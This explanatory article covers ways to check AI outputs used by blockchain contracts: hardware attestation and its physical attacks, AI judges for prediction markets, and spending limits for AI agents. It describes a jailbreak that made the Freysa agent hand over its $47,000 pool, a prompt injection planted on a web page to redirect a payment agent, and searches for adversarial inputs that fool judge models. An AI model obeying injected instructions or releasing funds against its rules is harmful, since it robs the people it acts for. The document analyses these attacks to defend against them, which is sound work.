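The software inside the TEE then creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It requests a quote, Intel's name for the signed certificate, from the chip. The quote contains the measurement, the chip's security version, and 64 bytes that the software can set freely. The software puts a hash of its public key there, which ties the key to the code. The chip signs the quote with a key that a chain of certificates links to a single root key held by Intel.

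Ana's wallet checks the quote before sending anything. Automata, a company that checks such certificates on blockchains, outlines the procedure in *DCAP*. The wallet gets Intel's current certificates and follows the signatures from the quote up to Intel's root. It then checks that the chip has its security updates and compares the measurement with the hash of the published code.

If everything matches, the wallet encrypts Ana's documents with the public key, so only the software inside can read them. The software runs the model and uses its private key to sign the request number, the score and a hash of the input. If the hardware is sound, a valid signature shows that the published software produced the score of 27.

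The measurement normally covers the code but not the weights, which load later from a disk that the operator controls. The published code therefore has to hash the weights and stop if they don't match the model's commitment. The security firm Trail of Bits found gaps of this kind when it audited the TEE system that WhatsApp uses for AI features. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fixed them. The auditors' first lesson was never to trust data that the measurement leaves out.

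### Checking the certificate in a contract

A contract cannot download Intel's certificates, so Automata keeps copies of them, along with Intel's lists of revoked certificates, on the blockchain. According to Automata's *Intel SGX/TDX DCAP*, a contract can use these copies to check the whole quote itself, or it can check a zero-knowledge proof that the quote passed the same test. The proof covers only the certificate check, which takes far less computation than running the model.

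| What the contract checks | Gas | Share of a 60-million-gas block |
|---|---|---|
| An Intel quote in full | 4–5 million | 7–8% |
| A zero-knowledge proof that an Intel quote is valid | 300,000 | 0.5% |
| An Amazon Nitro certificate in full | about 63 million | 105% |

The figures for the full checks come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The figure for the proof comes from a copy of Automata's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. According to that documentation, making a proof takes two to five minutes. Nitro is Amazon's system for isolating programs, and a full check of its certificate would not fit into an Ethereum block at the current limit.

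*Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* explains that much of the expense comes from Intel's use of P-256 signatures, which Ethereum contracts had no built-in way to check. Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade in December 2025 added a built-in way to check them, and Automata supports it, so the full check should become cheaper.

The lending contract can check the quote once, record the public key inside it, and afterwards check only the software's signature on each borrower's score, which takes about 3,000 gas. Spread over 1,000 loans, a 4-million-gas quote check adds 4,000 gas to each. The contract should still require a new quote every few days, because Intel may have revoked the chip's certificate in the meantime.

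A quote can be valid even when the code is unacceptable. Automata's contract verifies the quote and returns the machine's security status, its measurements and any applicable Intel security advisories. The lending contract then has to compare the measurements with its own approved list. OpenZeppelin (2025) describes the same two steps in its audit of another on-chain verifier. Anyone who can add entries to the list can replace the software that scores the loans.

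### How much slower models run

Protection adds work when data or commands travel between chips, but arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same tests with and without protection on a server with Intel TDX and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are one generation newer than the H100. MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. These results required tuned software. With a standard version of the serving program SGLang, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model lost 34% to 39% on one GPU.

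That loss came from the way SGLang reads back each new token. Normally it copies the token from the GPU while the next step is running. With protection on, the copy had to finish first, so the GPU sat idle for part of each step. Nvidia's patches let the copying overlap with the computation again. With the patches, a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on one GPU lost at most 0.6% in one set of tests and a median of 1.2% in another.

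Sending commands to the GPU also takes longer with protection on, by about 12 microseconds per command. In a separate test with vLLM, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights took 4.51 milliseconds per step without protection and 6.79 with it. vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, which accounts for 2.2 of the extra 2.28 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands as one bundle that the GPU replays. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the protected machine's extra time per step from 141% to 4%.

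Both researchers work at Confidential.ai. Nvidia reports similarly low figures, but it sells the hardware. An independent test on older equipment found larger losses. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested one H100 in Google's cloud for Anonym, part of Mozilla. With protection on, the first token arrived 21.8% later for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model and 27.8% later for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without protection, the server produced 17.7% and 21.1% more tokens per second. The team suggests reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity. It did not look for the causes, and better software might recover part of the loss.

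The performance loss is largest for short replies. When Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, it was about 14% for replies of 256 tokens and about 1% for replies of 2,048. Reading the prompt requires a lot of encrypted traffic between GPUs, and a longer reply spreads that overhead over more tokens. On a single H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) also found the largest overhead with short inputs and small batches. A credit score is only a token or two long, so the lending contract is close to the worst case, though a model that fits on one GPU avoids the traffic between GPUs.

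Some operators may not need a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Intel's SGX and TDX slowed Llama 2 by 4% to 10% when it ran on the CPU alone. Even the 39% loss with standard software is much smaller than FlashProve's 72-fold overhead.

### Whom the user now trusts

The certificate replaces the operator's word about which software ran. Ana and the lenders now depend on:

- the chip maker, whose root key vouches for every certificate
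- whoever has physical control of the machine
- the authors of the software inside
- anyone who can upgrade that software

Trust in the hardware also depends on the program that checks its certificate. *PT-2026-4820* (Positive Technologies, 2026) describes a flaw in a certificate-checking library from Phala, a company that rents out TEE servers. The library skipped one of the required signature checks, so it could accept certificates that Intel had never vouched for. Phala fixed the flaw in a later version. Users often don't run any check themselves. NEAR AI (2026), which sells private access to AI models, observed in August that in most deployments the operator checks its own certificates and asks customers to accept the result. NEAR AI added Intel as an outside checker.

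The chip maker is the hardest party to do without. The Ritual employee argues in the essay that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every chip they ship, but concedes that this is speculative. If they do, a government could compel the chip maker to hand over a machine's keys and the cloud company to hand over the machine's encrypted traffic, and could then read what the TEE was protecting. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and bar the recipient from disclosing the demand.

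### Whoever holds the machine

An Intel certificate identifies the chip and the software but not their location. According to the same essay, a certificate from a hosting company's server is indistinguishable from one from an attacker's garage. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers showed why this matters.

The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks affected Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. With WireTap, researchers with physical access to a server obtained its signing key and forged certificates that Intel's own checking software accepted. They used a forged certificate to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, and received the secret on which the network's privacy depended.

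On 28 October 2025, the WireTap team disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extended the problem to newer servers with DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that equipment costing under $1,000 was enough to forge TDX certificates with Intel's highest security status. The team also broke protections on AMD's latest server chips. They ran unprotected GPU work and still passed Nvidia's attestation by using a certificate from a different computer. They also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles Ethereum blocks, could read the system's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

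Intel and AMD did not treat these results as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that attacks of this type were out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update cannot fix the memory encryption in existing chips. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another physical attack on both companies' chips.

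In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post about TEE.fail on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier objected that such hardware should guard against physical access. The makers can reply that they designed server TEEs for data centres, where guards and locks keep strangers away from the machines. That defence works for a bank that rents servers from Google and worries about other tenants or a hacked hypervisor, but not for a lending network that lets anyone with a valid certificate score loans, because the most likely attacker there owns the machine. An operator who bought the attack equipment could certify a score of 27 for any number of friends, and each could borrow $10,000 with less collateral than the rules require.

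The Ritual employee's essay reports that every network that published a response either already restricted who could take part or began to do so. After WireTap, Phala moved from SGX to TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode, both of which TEE.fail later undermined. When TEE.fail appeared, Phala (2025) acknowledged that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs.

### The software inside and whoever can change it

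Two incidents in November 2026, both unrelated to broken chips, came to light while outsiders were testing whether AI providers protected customer data. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. In response to this research, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the aggregator had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its list of services that promise not to keep prompts.

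OpenRouter didn't name the three. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala was apparently one of them. Phala sells only TEE-based inference, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the protection was not in force. The attackers also got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller judges that the TEE would have stopped the breach if Phala had used it properly, and notes that an outside developer had already reported similar problems. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent none after 11 November.

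At NEAR AI the protection was on, but an outsider exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, the serving program, and ran their own code on a protected server. According to Miller, NEAR AI had left an administrative function without a password, and a bug in the company's own software exposed it to the outside. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder downloaded account details of about 100 users. The intruder also got into 18 AI agents on an older system that did not run in a TEE, and took their chat histories, settings and logs. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, as the server processed them.

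A certificate would not have warned NEAR AI's customers of the flaw, because it was in the code that the measurement identified. Intel's checks, which the company had added in August, would not have warned them either, because Intel checks whether the certificate is valid, not whether the code is safe.

In an earlier incident, in June 2026, an attacker found a way to alter the software on other customers' protected machines in Phala's cloud service and copied the secrets they held. Phala reported that the attack affected only machines whose keys it managed off the blockchain. Machines where a smart contract managed the keys were unaffected, presumably because the contract would not release keys to software it had not approved.

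### Public logs, reproducible builds and more than one maker

Miller points out that TEE providers are overrepresented among the three that OpenRouter dropped, since they carry at most 0.5% of its traffic. The sample is tiny, though, and the leading laboratories haven't given up on the technology. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Developers of these systems propose several remedies, each addressing a different part of the trust that remains.

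A reproducible build produces a bit-for-bit identical file whenever someone compiles the same source code. Without one, outsiders cannot connect a measurement to the published code, so an operator could publish one program and run another. The large cloud companies do not yet offer reproducible builds for all the software that TEEs rely on. Google signs and publishes the firmware that starts its protected machines, but not the firmware's source code. Microsoft published the source code of the layer that manages its protected machines, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version matches it.

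Public logs keep a dated record of certificates and code changes, so a secret upgrade leaves a trace and outsiders can check what ran on any given day. The lending contract can also apply its one-week delay to new software by refusing any measurement that has been in the log for less than a week.

Both remedies depend on someone reading the code. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July 2026. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions had no password, but it missed the two flaws that the intruder later used. Miller also describes a weakness in the encryption of Venice, a reseller of private inference, that could let an insider read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed it, including Miller's own. Public code lets reviewers look for flaws, but the only professional audit Miller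 knows of is one from 2025 of dstack, the software that both Phala's and NEAR AI's services run on.

Automata offers on-chain checks for certificates from Intel, AMD and Amazon, so a contract could require matching scores from two machines with different makers. A dishonest operator would then have to defeat both. This helps if one maker's root key leaks, but it helps less against physical attacks, since TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD. Both machines would also usually need Nvidia GPUs. They would have to use the repeatable kernels described earlier, or their scores might differ even without cheating.

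None of these measures shows where a machine is. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement specification lets a hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular chip, but the tools for it had not yet shipped when the Ritual employee wrote. In a separate project, Proof of Cloud, people inspect machines and vouch for their location. Either would make the garage attack much harder, but the user would have to trust the hosting company or the inspectors, and many blockchain projects adopted TEEs to avoid that kind of trust. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google until 2025, says in a statement quoted in the essay that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad threat model. Glaze describes a more modest aim, which is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

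Using more TEEs to score a loan makes a false score easier to detect but the borrower's data harder to keep secret. If several operators score the same loan, one honest machine is enough to reveal a false score, which is Buterin's 1-of-N case. But Ana's salary records could leak from any machine that receives them, so keeping them secret requires every operator to be trustworthy and every chip to be secure (N of N). The lenders can reasonably ask for more machines when the loan is large and the data is public. When the data is private, Ana is better off using a single machine in a data centre she has reason to trust, and sending it only the data the model needs.

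## AI as judge: when the question is whether the answer is right

The promised model misread the image of the farmer's field, where green weeds covered the dead wheat. A proof, a second run or a hardware certificate would only have confirmed that this model ran, so none of them would have helped the farmer. To pay correctly, the drought contract needs a fact about the field, which it cannot get on its own.

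A contract cannot read a web page or call the operator's server, so someone outside has to report the fact, and the contract acts on the report whether or not it is true. Engineers call this the oracle problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a Yale thesis, cites 41 attacks in 2022 in which manipulated reports cost blockchain finance projects more than $400 million.

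Prices are easy to check. Many exchanges publish the price of bitcoin, for example, so an oracle service can combine their figures, and one false figure makes little difference. No such feed exists for whether a crop has failed, a borrower has committed fraud or two countries have made peace. A contract has to rely on someone's judgment for these, and the most experience with this comes from prediction markets.

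### How Polymarket settles a disputed fact

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A "Yes" share that costs 19 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 19%. Polymarket, which runs such markets on a blockchain, handled more than $33 billion in trades in 2025, according to Kota.

Most Polymarket questions go to an oracle run by a project called UMA. The oracle works like the optimistic verification of AI runs described earlier. Under Polymarket's current rules, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market pays out. Objecting requires a bond of the same size and starts a second round with a new proposal. If someone disputes that proposal too, holders of UMA's token vote on the outcome. They debate for one or two days on the chat service Discord and then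 vote for about two more, so a disputed market takes four to six days in all.

Only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed, according to Kota. When a vote takes place, token holders submit hidden votes and reveal them later, so that nobody can copy anyone else. The contract cannot independently check which answer is right, so those who vote against the majority lose part of their stake. A voter therefore earns money by predicting how the others will vote. Usually the easiest prediction is that they will vote truthfully, but that is less clear when the question is ambiguous.

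One such question was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. On 24 June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Outlets including the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times* described the outfit as a suit or something like one, according to The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket*. Someone proposed "Yes", and others disputed it.

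The question went to three votes. In the disputes of 25 and 30 June, when the market still had time to run, 92.74% and then 93.76% of the staked tokens were cast for "No Suit Yet", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. In the final dispute, of 4 July, 93.25% were cast for "No Suit" and 5.44% for "Yes". The market settled as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million in trades, a total that counts every purchase and sale and so exceeds the sum at stake at the end. Around the final vote, the price of "Yes" fell from 19 cents to 4. Someone who had bought 1,000 shares at 19 cents lost $190, and would have received $1,000 if the voters had agreed with the BBC.

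The 19-cent price shows that traders thought "Yes" unlikely, even though they could see the photographs and the press coverage. Polymarket Guide notes that they priced the shares in line with earlier rulings. By then they were betting much more on how the token holders would vote than on what Zelensky had worn.

UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, defended the system to Tim Craig of DL News, arguing that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules because they profit from its long-term health. They do have that incentive, but a voter who also holds a large bet may have a stronger incentive to vote for that bet. The incentive to follow the rules is also weaker when a few people hold most of the tokens. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine holders controlled half the voting power in a dispute over whether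 an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. A month later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

UMA's design relies on it costing more to buy enough tokens to control a vote than the buyer could win. The deposits described in the section on re-running models rely on the same calculation, which has the same weakness here. The tokens secure every open market at once, and the bets can grow without any rise in the tokens' value.

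### Fixing the judge before the betting starts

In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed letting a language model, which holds no tokens and has placed no bets, settle such questions. His article *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, written for the research arm of a16z crypto, a large investor in blockchain companies, describes the procedure. Whoever creates a market specifies the exact version of the model, the full prompt and the sources the model may consult, and a commitment to all of this goes on the blockchain before trading starts. Traders can inspect the arrangement and stay away if they dislike it. When the event is over, the model runs with the committed prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

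Hall argues that such a judge is hard to manipulate, because nobody can bribe it and its weights don't change after the commitment. It will make mistakes, but Hall writes that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", since traders who know which model is judging can allow for its usual errors.

That standard would have helped in the suit market, since traders could have asked the committed model in advance what it counts as a suit. But it would not make the price a better guide to events. One of Hall's complaints is that prices now mix the likelihood of an event with guesses about how the voters will rule. If traders know how a model reads ambiguous cases, their guesses about the ruling will be better, but the price will still reflect those guesses as well as the likelihood of the event.

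An AI judge told to use the same source as the market would also have failed in two of Hall's other examples. One market, on control of territory in Ukraine, depended on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. Another, on when a US government shutdown would end, was settled using the website of the Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the office updated its site on the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Naming several independent sources in the prompt would be better, but the model would then have to use judgment to weigh them.

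A commitment is also useless if nobody can tell whether the operator honoured it. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to Hall, argues that AI judges could fix prediction markets only if others can reproduce their decisions. They usually can't when the model runs behind a company's service, because the answer may change with the server's load and the company may retire the version named in the contract before the event takes place. A web search made a day later also returns different pages, so the judge's record has to include everything it read.

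### Live use in 2026

Gensyn, the company behind the Verde dispute system, opened a market platform called Delphi in 2026 that works largely as Hall proposed. The research arm that published Hall's article belongs to one of Gensyn's investors. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says that a market's creator chooses between a fast judge and a verifiable one. The fast judge is a leading commercial model from Gensyn's list, and traders must trust its operator. The verifiable judge is an open model running in software that gives identical results on different machines and issues a receipt, so anyone can repeat the run. Markets that use the verifiable judge take a little longer to settle.

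The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reported "millions" in trading volume during the test phase. Gensyn has published no figures on how often its judges are right. It learned from the tests that a vague prompt is the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, and it now gives creators templates that ask for definitions, sources and rules for edge cases, with separate versions for topics such as sports and politics. The company says that a bad settlement can at least be traced to a specific prompt, model and run. A trader who lost money may learn why the answer was wrong, but the market's contract can't be changed after launch.

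### How often AI judges are right

*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, from the oracle company Chainlink, reports the largest published test. It tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on settling 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each from a market with more than $100,000 in trades. The system rewrote each question to make its dates explicit, collected web pages and then reasoned to an answer. It matched the official outcome in 89.3% of cases overall, with 99.7% in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics. Many errors involved time, as when the model had to count how often someone had posted about a subject in a month, or say which of two announcements came first.

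An error rate of 10.7% means about 178 wrong payouts. The true rate could be higher. Kota notes that the researchers didn't exclude events that might have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its score, and that heavily traded markets get more press coverage than most. The true rate could also be lower, because the test treated Polymarket's own settlement as the truth and would have marked a judge wrong for ruling that Zelensky had worn a suit.

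Kota tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange whose staff settle its markets. All the events ended after the models' training cutoffs. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model that the thesis calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. For each question, all three received the same web pages, up to ten. Individually, the models were right 81% to 82% of the time. UMA's own bot proposes answers for about half a cent each. The thesis reports the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another.

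These models are all old, and current ones reason far better. But some of the errors had little to do with reasoning. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the pages the search returned mentioned him, and all three models answered "No". A stronger model given the same pages would probably give the same answer, unless it recognized that the pages were out of date and searched again.

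### Panels of models

Asking several models and following the majority looks like an obvious improvement. If five judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three err on the same question:

$$\binom53(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom54(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5=0.0081+0.00045+0.00001\approx0.86\%.$$

The panel makes less than a tenth as many mistakes as a single judge. But the judges could share a flaw. If they all learned from much the same web pages, for instance, the same misleading article might lead them all to the wrong answer on 5% of questions. The majority would then be wrong on at least those 5%, however many judges are on the panel. For this case, the table keeps each judge's total error rate at 10%.

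| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, with a shared flaw on 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.0% |

Kota's results resemble the right-hand column. Three independent models that are each right 82% of the time should reach about 91% by majority vote. The actual majority vote reached 82.9%. Giving more weight to more confident models raised this to 83.4%, one percentage point above the best single model. All three models gave the same wrong answer on about 114 questions, nearly 10% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced about seven such cases. One of these questions was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. Each model noticed that the pages implied cuts of about $825 billion, but answered "No" because no page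 said outright that the bill had become law.

Letting the models debate didn't help. When each model could read the other two's reasoning and revise its answer, the panel's accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota attributes the drop to wrong but confident-sounding models persuading correct ones. The thesis's counts cast doubt on that as the main cause. The models changed only 88 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two. Most of the gap must have existed before the debate, perhaps because the debating panel used different prompts.

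GenLayer, a blockchain project built around panels of this kind, was still running test networks in January 2026 and said its main network was near. Its contracts can ask a model a question in plain language or read a web page. GenLayer picks a validator at random to propose an answer, and a small random group of other validators, connected to different language models, then votes on it. According to a post by DAIC Capital, the first panel has at least five members, including the proposer, and a losing party can appeal to a larger one.

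Two models rarely write the same sentence, so the contract's developer defines which answers the validators treat as equivalent, such as two summaries with the same main point. GenLayer calls this the Equivalence Principle. Under it, the machines don't need to do identical arithmetic, but a dishonest proposer has some room to alter the answer, as with the rounding tolerance in the lending contract. The more loosely the rule is written, the more room there is.

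GenLayer's validators choose their own models. If a validator loses money by disagreeing with the majority, its safest choice is the model most other validators use. The panel could then drift towards a single model, and validators would share more errors.

Chainlink applied the panel idea to a narrower task in a 2024 pilot with the securities settlement company Euroclear, the bank messaging network Swift and several financial firms. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read companies' announcements of events such as dividends and mergers, and the system combined their answers into one record. Panels suit this task better than disputes about the news. A dividend's payment date, for example, is written in the announcement, so an error is more likely to come from one model than from a misleading source that affects them all. Chainlink's own researchers still doubt that consensus alone is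 enough, because language models increasingly share training data and combining their outputs may not remove the biases they have in common.

### Buterin's four roles

The discussion so far assumes that nobody is trying to fool the judge, but Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thinks somebody will. His *Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications* (2024) treats a blockchain application as a game and sorts the uses of AI by the role AI plays in it.

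| Role of the AI | Example | Buterin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Player | trading bots, models that bet in prediction markets | most workable |
| Interface | a wallet that explains what the user is about to sign | promising but risky |
| Rules | an AI judge whose answer a contract enforces | needs extreme caution |
| Objective | a shared AI that no one controls, built and run through the blockchain | long-term and interesting |

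The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) quotes Buterin as calling the uses that keep the existing rules but replace some human players with AI "the most immediately promising". An AI player that makes a mistake loses its own money, and others profit by correcting it, whereas the contract enforces an AI judge's mistake against everyone.

Buterin argues that using AI as rules is a problem whether the model is hidden or open. If the model is hidden, outsiders can't check how it works, so it is no better than a service run by one company. If it is open, an attacker can download it, search in private for an adversarial example (an input constructed to fool the model), and then submit that input to the real contract.

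If the judge's model is open, an attacker can search for an input that fools it before submitting anything. Suppose one in 10,000 wordings of a loan application would make the lending contract's model give a bad borrower a good score. An applicant with a single try would almost certainly fail. One with a copy of the model can test 50,000 wordings at home and has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Methods that use the weights to guide the search need far fewer tries. Repeatable arithmetic, which lets honest checkers verify the judge, also guarantees that the contract's run will match the attacker's.

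The attack requires control over something the model reads. An applicant writes the application, and a freelancer writes the work that an AI judge reviews to decide payment. A trader in the suit market writes neither the prompt nor the BBC's reports, and would have to plant text on a page that the judge reads. The danger therefore depends heavily on who supplies the input, a point that Buterin's short version of the dilemma omits. The danger remains when the input comes from the physical world. Buterin cites experiments in which people fooled face recognition by wearing a printed patch on the forehead, and a farmer might in principle lay out tarpaulins that make a healthy field look dead from above.

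Cryptography has made hidden models easier to check since 2024. With a system like FlashProve, the owner of a hidden model can prove which model gave an answer and how it scored on test cases that outsiders choose. Buterin anticipated such proofs and objected that they take a lot of computation and that attackers can fool models they have never seen. The computation required has since fallen sharply, though it is still high.

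The other objection stands. Buterin quotes a 2016 paper which found that an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model and practise on it. Buterin suggests limiting who can query the model and how often, and keeping its training data secret. World, the identity project then called Worldcoin, limits access by having its model accept only images signed by the project's own eye-scanning device.

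Hiding the model also leaves its owner as the only person who can test it freely. An operator who bets in a market that its own hidden model will judge can find out which planted article would change the verdict, and every proof that the model ran correctly would still be valid. Preventing this would require that no single party hold all the weights. Buterin describes such a system, which splits the model among many computers that calculate jointly on encrypted pieces, and warns that it may be too slow to compete and that the participants may collude.

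Once attackers find an input that fools an AI judge, they can reuse it against every contract that has committed to the same model and a similar prompt. Buterin warned that if someone builds a prediction market on an AI oracle and an attacker finds its weakness, a lot of money could be lost at once. Defenders of AI judges can fairly say that people are no harder to fool in a single case, since token holders have conflicts of interest and human judges take bribes. But a briber has to pay again for each vote.

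### Freysa

In November 2024 an anonymous team set up a public test of this kind with real money. Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had public instructions never to release it. Anyone could pay to send Freysa a message, and whoever persuaded it to transfer the funds would keep them. Most of each fee went into the pool, and the price per message rose from about $10 to about $450.

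The first 481 messages failed. Some senders posed as security auditors, and others argued that a transfer would not break the rules. In message 482, the sender announced a new session on an administrator's terminal that replaced the earlier instructions, told Freysa that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, and offered to contribute $100 to the treasury. Freysa accepted by calling that function, which sent the sender the whole pool, about $47,000.

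The model computed its output correctly from its weights, its instructions and the message it received, and the transfer followed. The run would therefore have passed every check described in the earlier sections. The fees also served as a limit on queries, which is the defence Buterin recommends. They made the attack slower and more expensive, but it still succeeded within 482 attempts.

Freysa was a game, and its players knew they were attacking it. An AI that hands out grants would face the same messages without the announcement. In September 2025, after a similar warning about another AI system, Buterin predicted that if an AI allocates funding, people will put a jailbreak and a demand for all the money wherever they can, as ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reported. (A jailbreak is a text that gets a model to ignore its instructions.)

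### Keeping a person at the end

Buterin's preferred alternative, "info finance", makes the AI systems players again. In the version his 2024 essay describes, thousands of models bet in small markets on questions such as whether a post breaks a site's rules or an application is a scam. A $50 subsidy per market would interest few people but could attract many models. Anyone can dispute a result through several rounds with rising stakes. AI systems handle the early rounds, and people decide only the few cases where both sides have staked a lot of money. A model with a known weakness loses money to others that exploit it, which gives its owner a reason to fix it.

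This arrangement still needs judges at the top, and bettors below them will bet honestly only if they expect those judges to be honest. It leaves people fewer questions to answer, but those people must still be trusted. The suit market had a final round of judging like this.

Kota's data suggest sending people the questions on which the models disagree or are less confident. The three models agreed with above-median average confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. When they split two to one, they were right only 58% of the time. An insurer could use the same rule for the drought contract, paying at once when a panel is unanimous and confident and sending an inspector otherwise. At the same rates, the panel would settle about 470 of 1,000 claims on its own and get about ten of those wrong.

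Those ten are why a farmer should keep the week for calling an inspector, even after a unanimous verdict. The insurer needs the same right. Kota measured the 97.9% on questions where nobody was trying to deceive the models, and if a farmer finds an image that fools all three, it will also make them confident.

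## AI agents that hold keys and make payments

A contract that relies on an AI judge enforces the judge's answer even when it is wrong, but a contract can check each payment an AI agent makes without checking how the agent decided to make it. The AI agent Freysa gave away its prize pool, which only its written instructions protected. If a contract had also capped its payments at $50 a day, the winner would have received $50 instead of $47,000.

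### Limits built into the account

One private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account, so an agent that holds the key can spend the whole balance. A smart account is a contract that holds the money and applies rules to each payment. The owner keeps a master key and gives the agent a separate key with fewer permissions.

Suppose the farmer with the drought insurance wants an agent to buy satellite images of the fields, as evidence in case the insurer's model misreads one. The farmer puts $3,000 into a smart account in USDC, a stablecoin (a token meant to keep a steady price) that its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem for a dollar. The account enforces these rules:

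- The agent's key can spend up to $50 a day, counted from midnight.
- It can pay only the three image suppliers on a list.
- It expires after 30 days unless the farmer renews it.
- The agent can propose a new supplier, but the account waits two days before adding it, and the farmer can cancel in the meantime.
- A payment that takes the day's total above $50 needs the farmer's signature too.

On an ordinary day, the agent finds a $4 image, signs a payment request with its key and sends it to the account. The account's code confirms that the key hasn't expired, the supplier is on the list and the day's total would be $4. It then pays the supplier, which leaves the agent $46 to spend until midnight.

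The next day, the agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted a notice saying that the suppliers have changed their payment address and that customers must move their balance there. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the text it reads in the same form. The agent signs a payment of $3,000, and the account rejects it because the farmer hasn't signed. The agent then tries $50, which the account rejects because the address isn't on the list. If the agent proposes the address as a new supplier, the farmer has two days to notice.

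Without the list, the attacker could take $50 a day for as long as the key worked. A 30-day key issued at noon is valid on 31 calendar days, counting the half-days at either end, so the attacker could take at most 31 × $50 = $1,550. If the farmer cancels the key within a day of the first theft, the attacker can take at most $100, with $50 just before midnight and $50 just after. A $50 limit on any 24-hour period would reduce that to $50.

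| Limits on the agent's key | Most the attacker can take |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary account) | $3,000 |
| $50 a day for 30 days | $1,550 |
| $50 a day, and the farmer cancels the key within a day | $100 |
| $50 a day, approved suppliers only | nothing, unless the attacker controls a supplier |

Even with the list, a deceived agent could waste $1,550 on images nobody needs. The rules also cover only what their designer thought of. For example, many tokens let an account approve another contract to withdraw money later, so the smart account has to count an approval as spending. Spending rules also can't stop an agent from leaking the farmer's bank records in a free web request.

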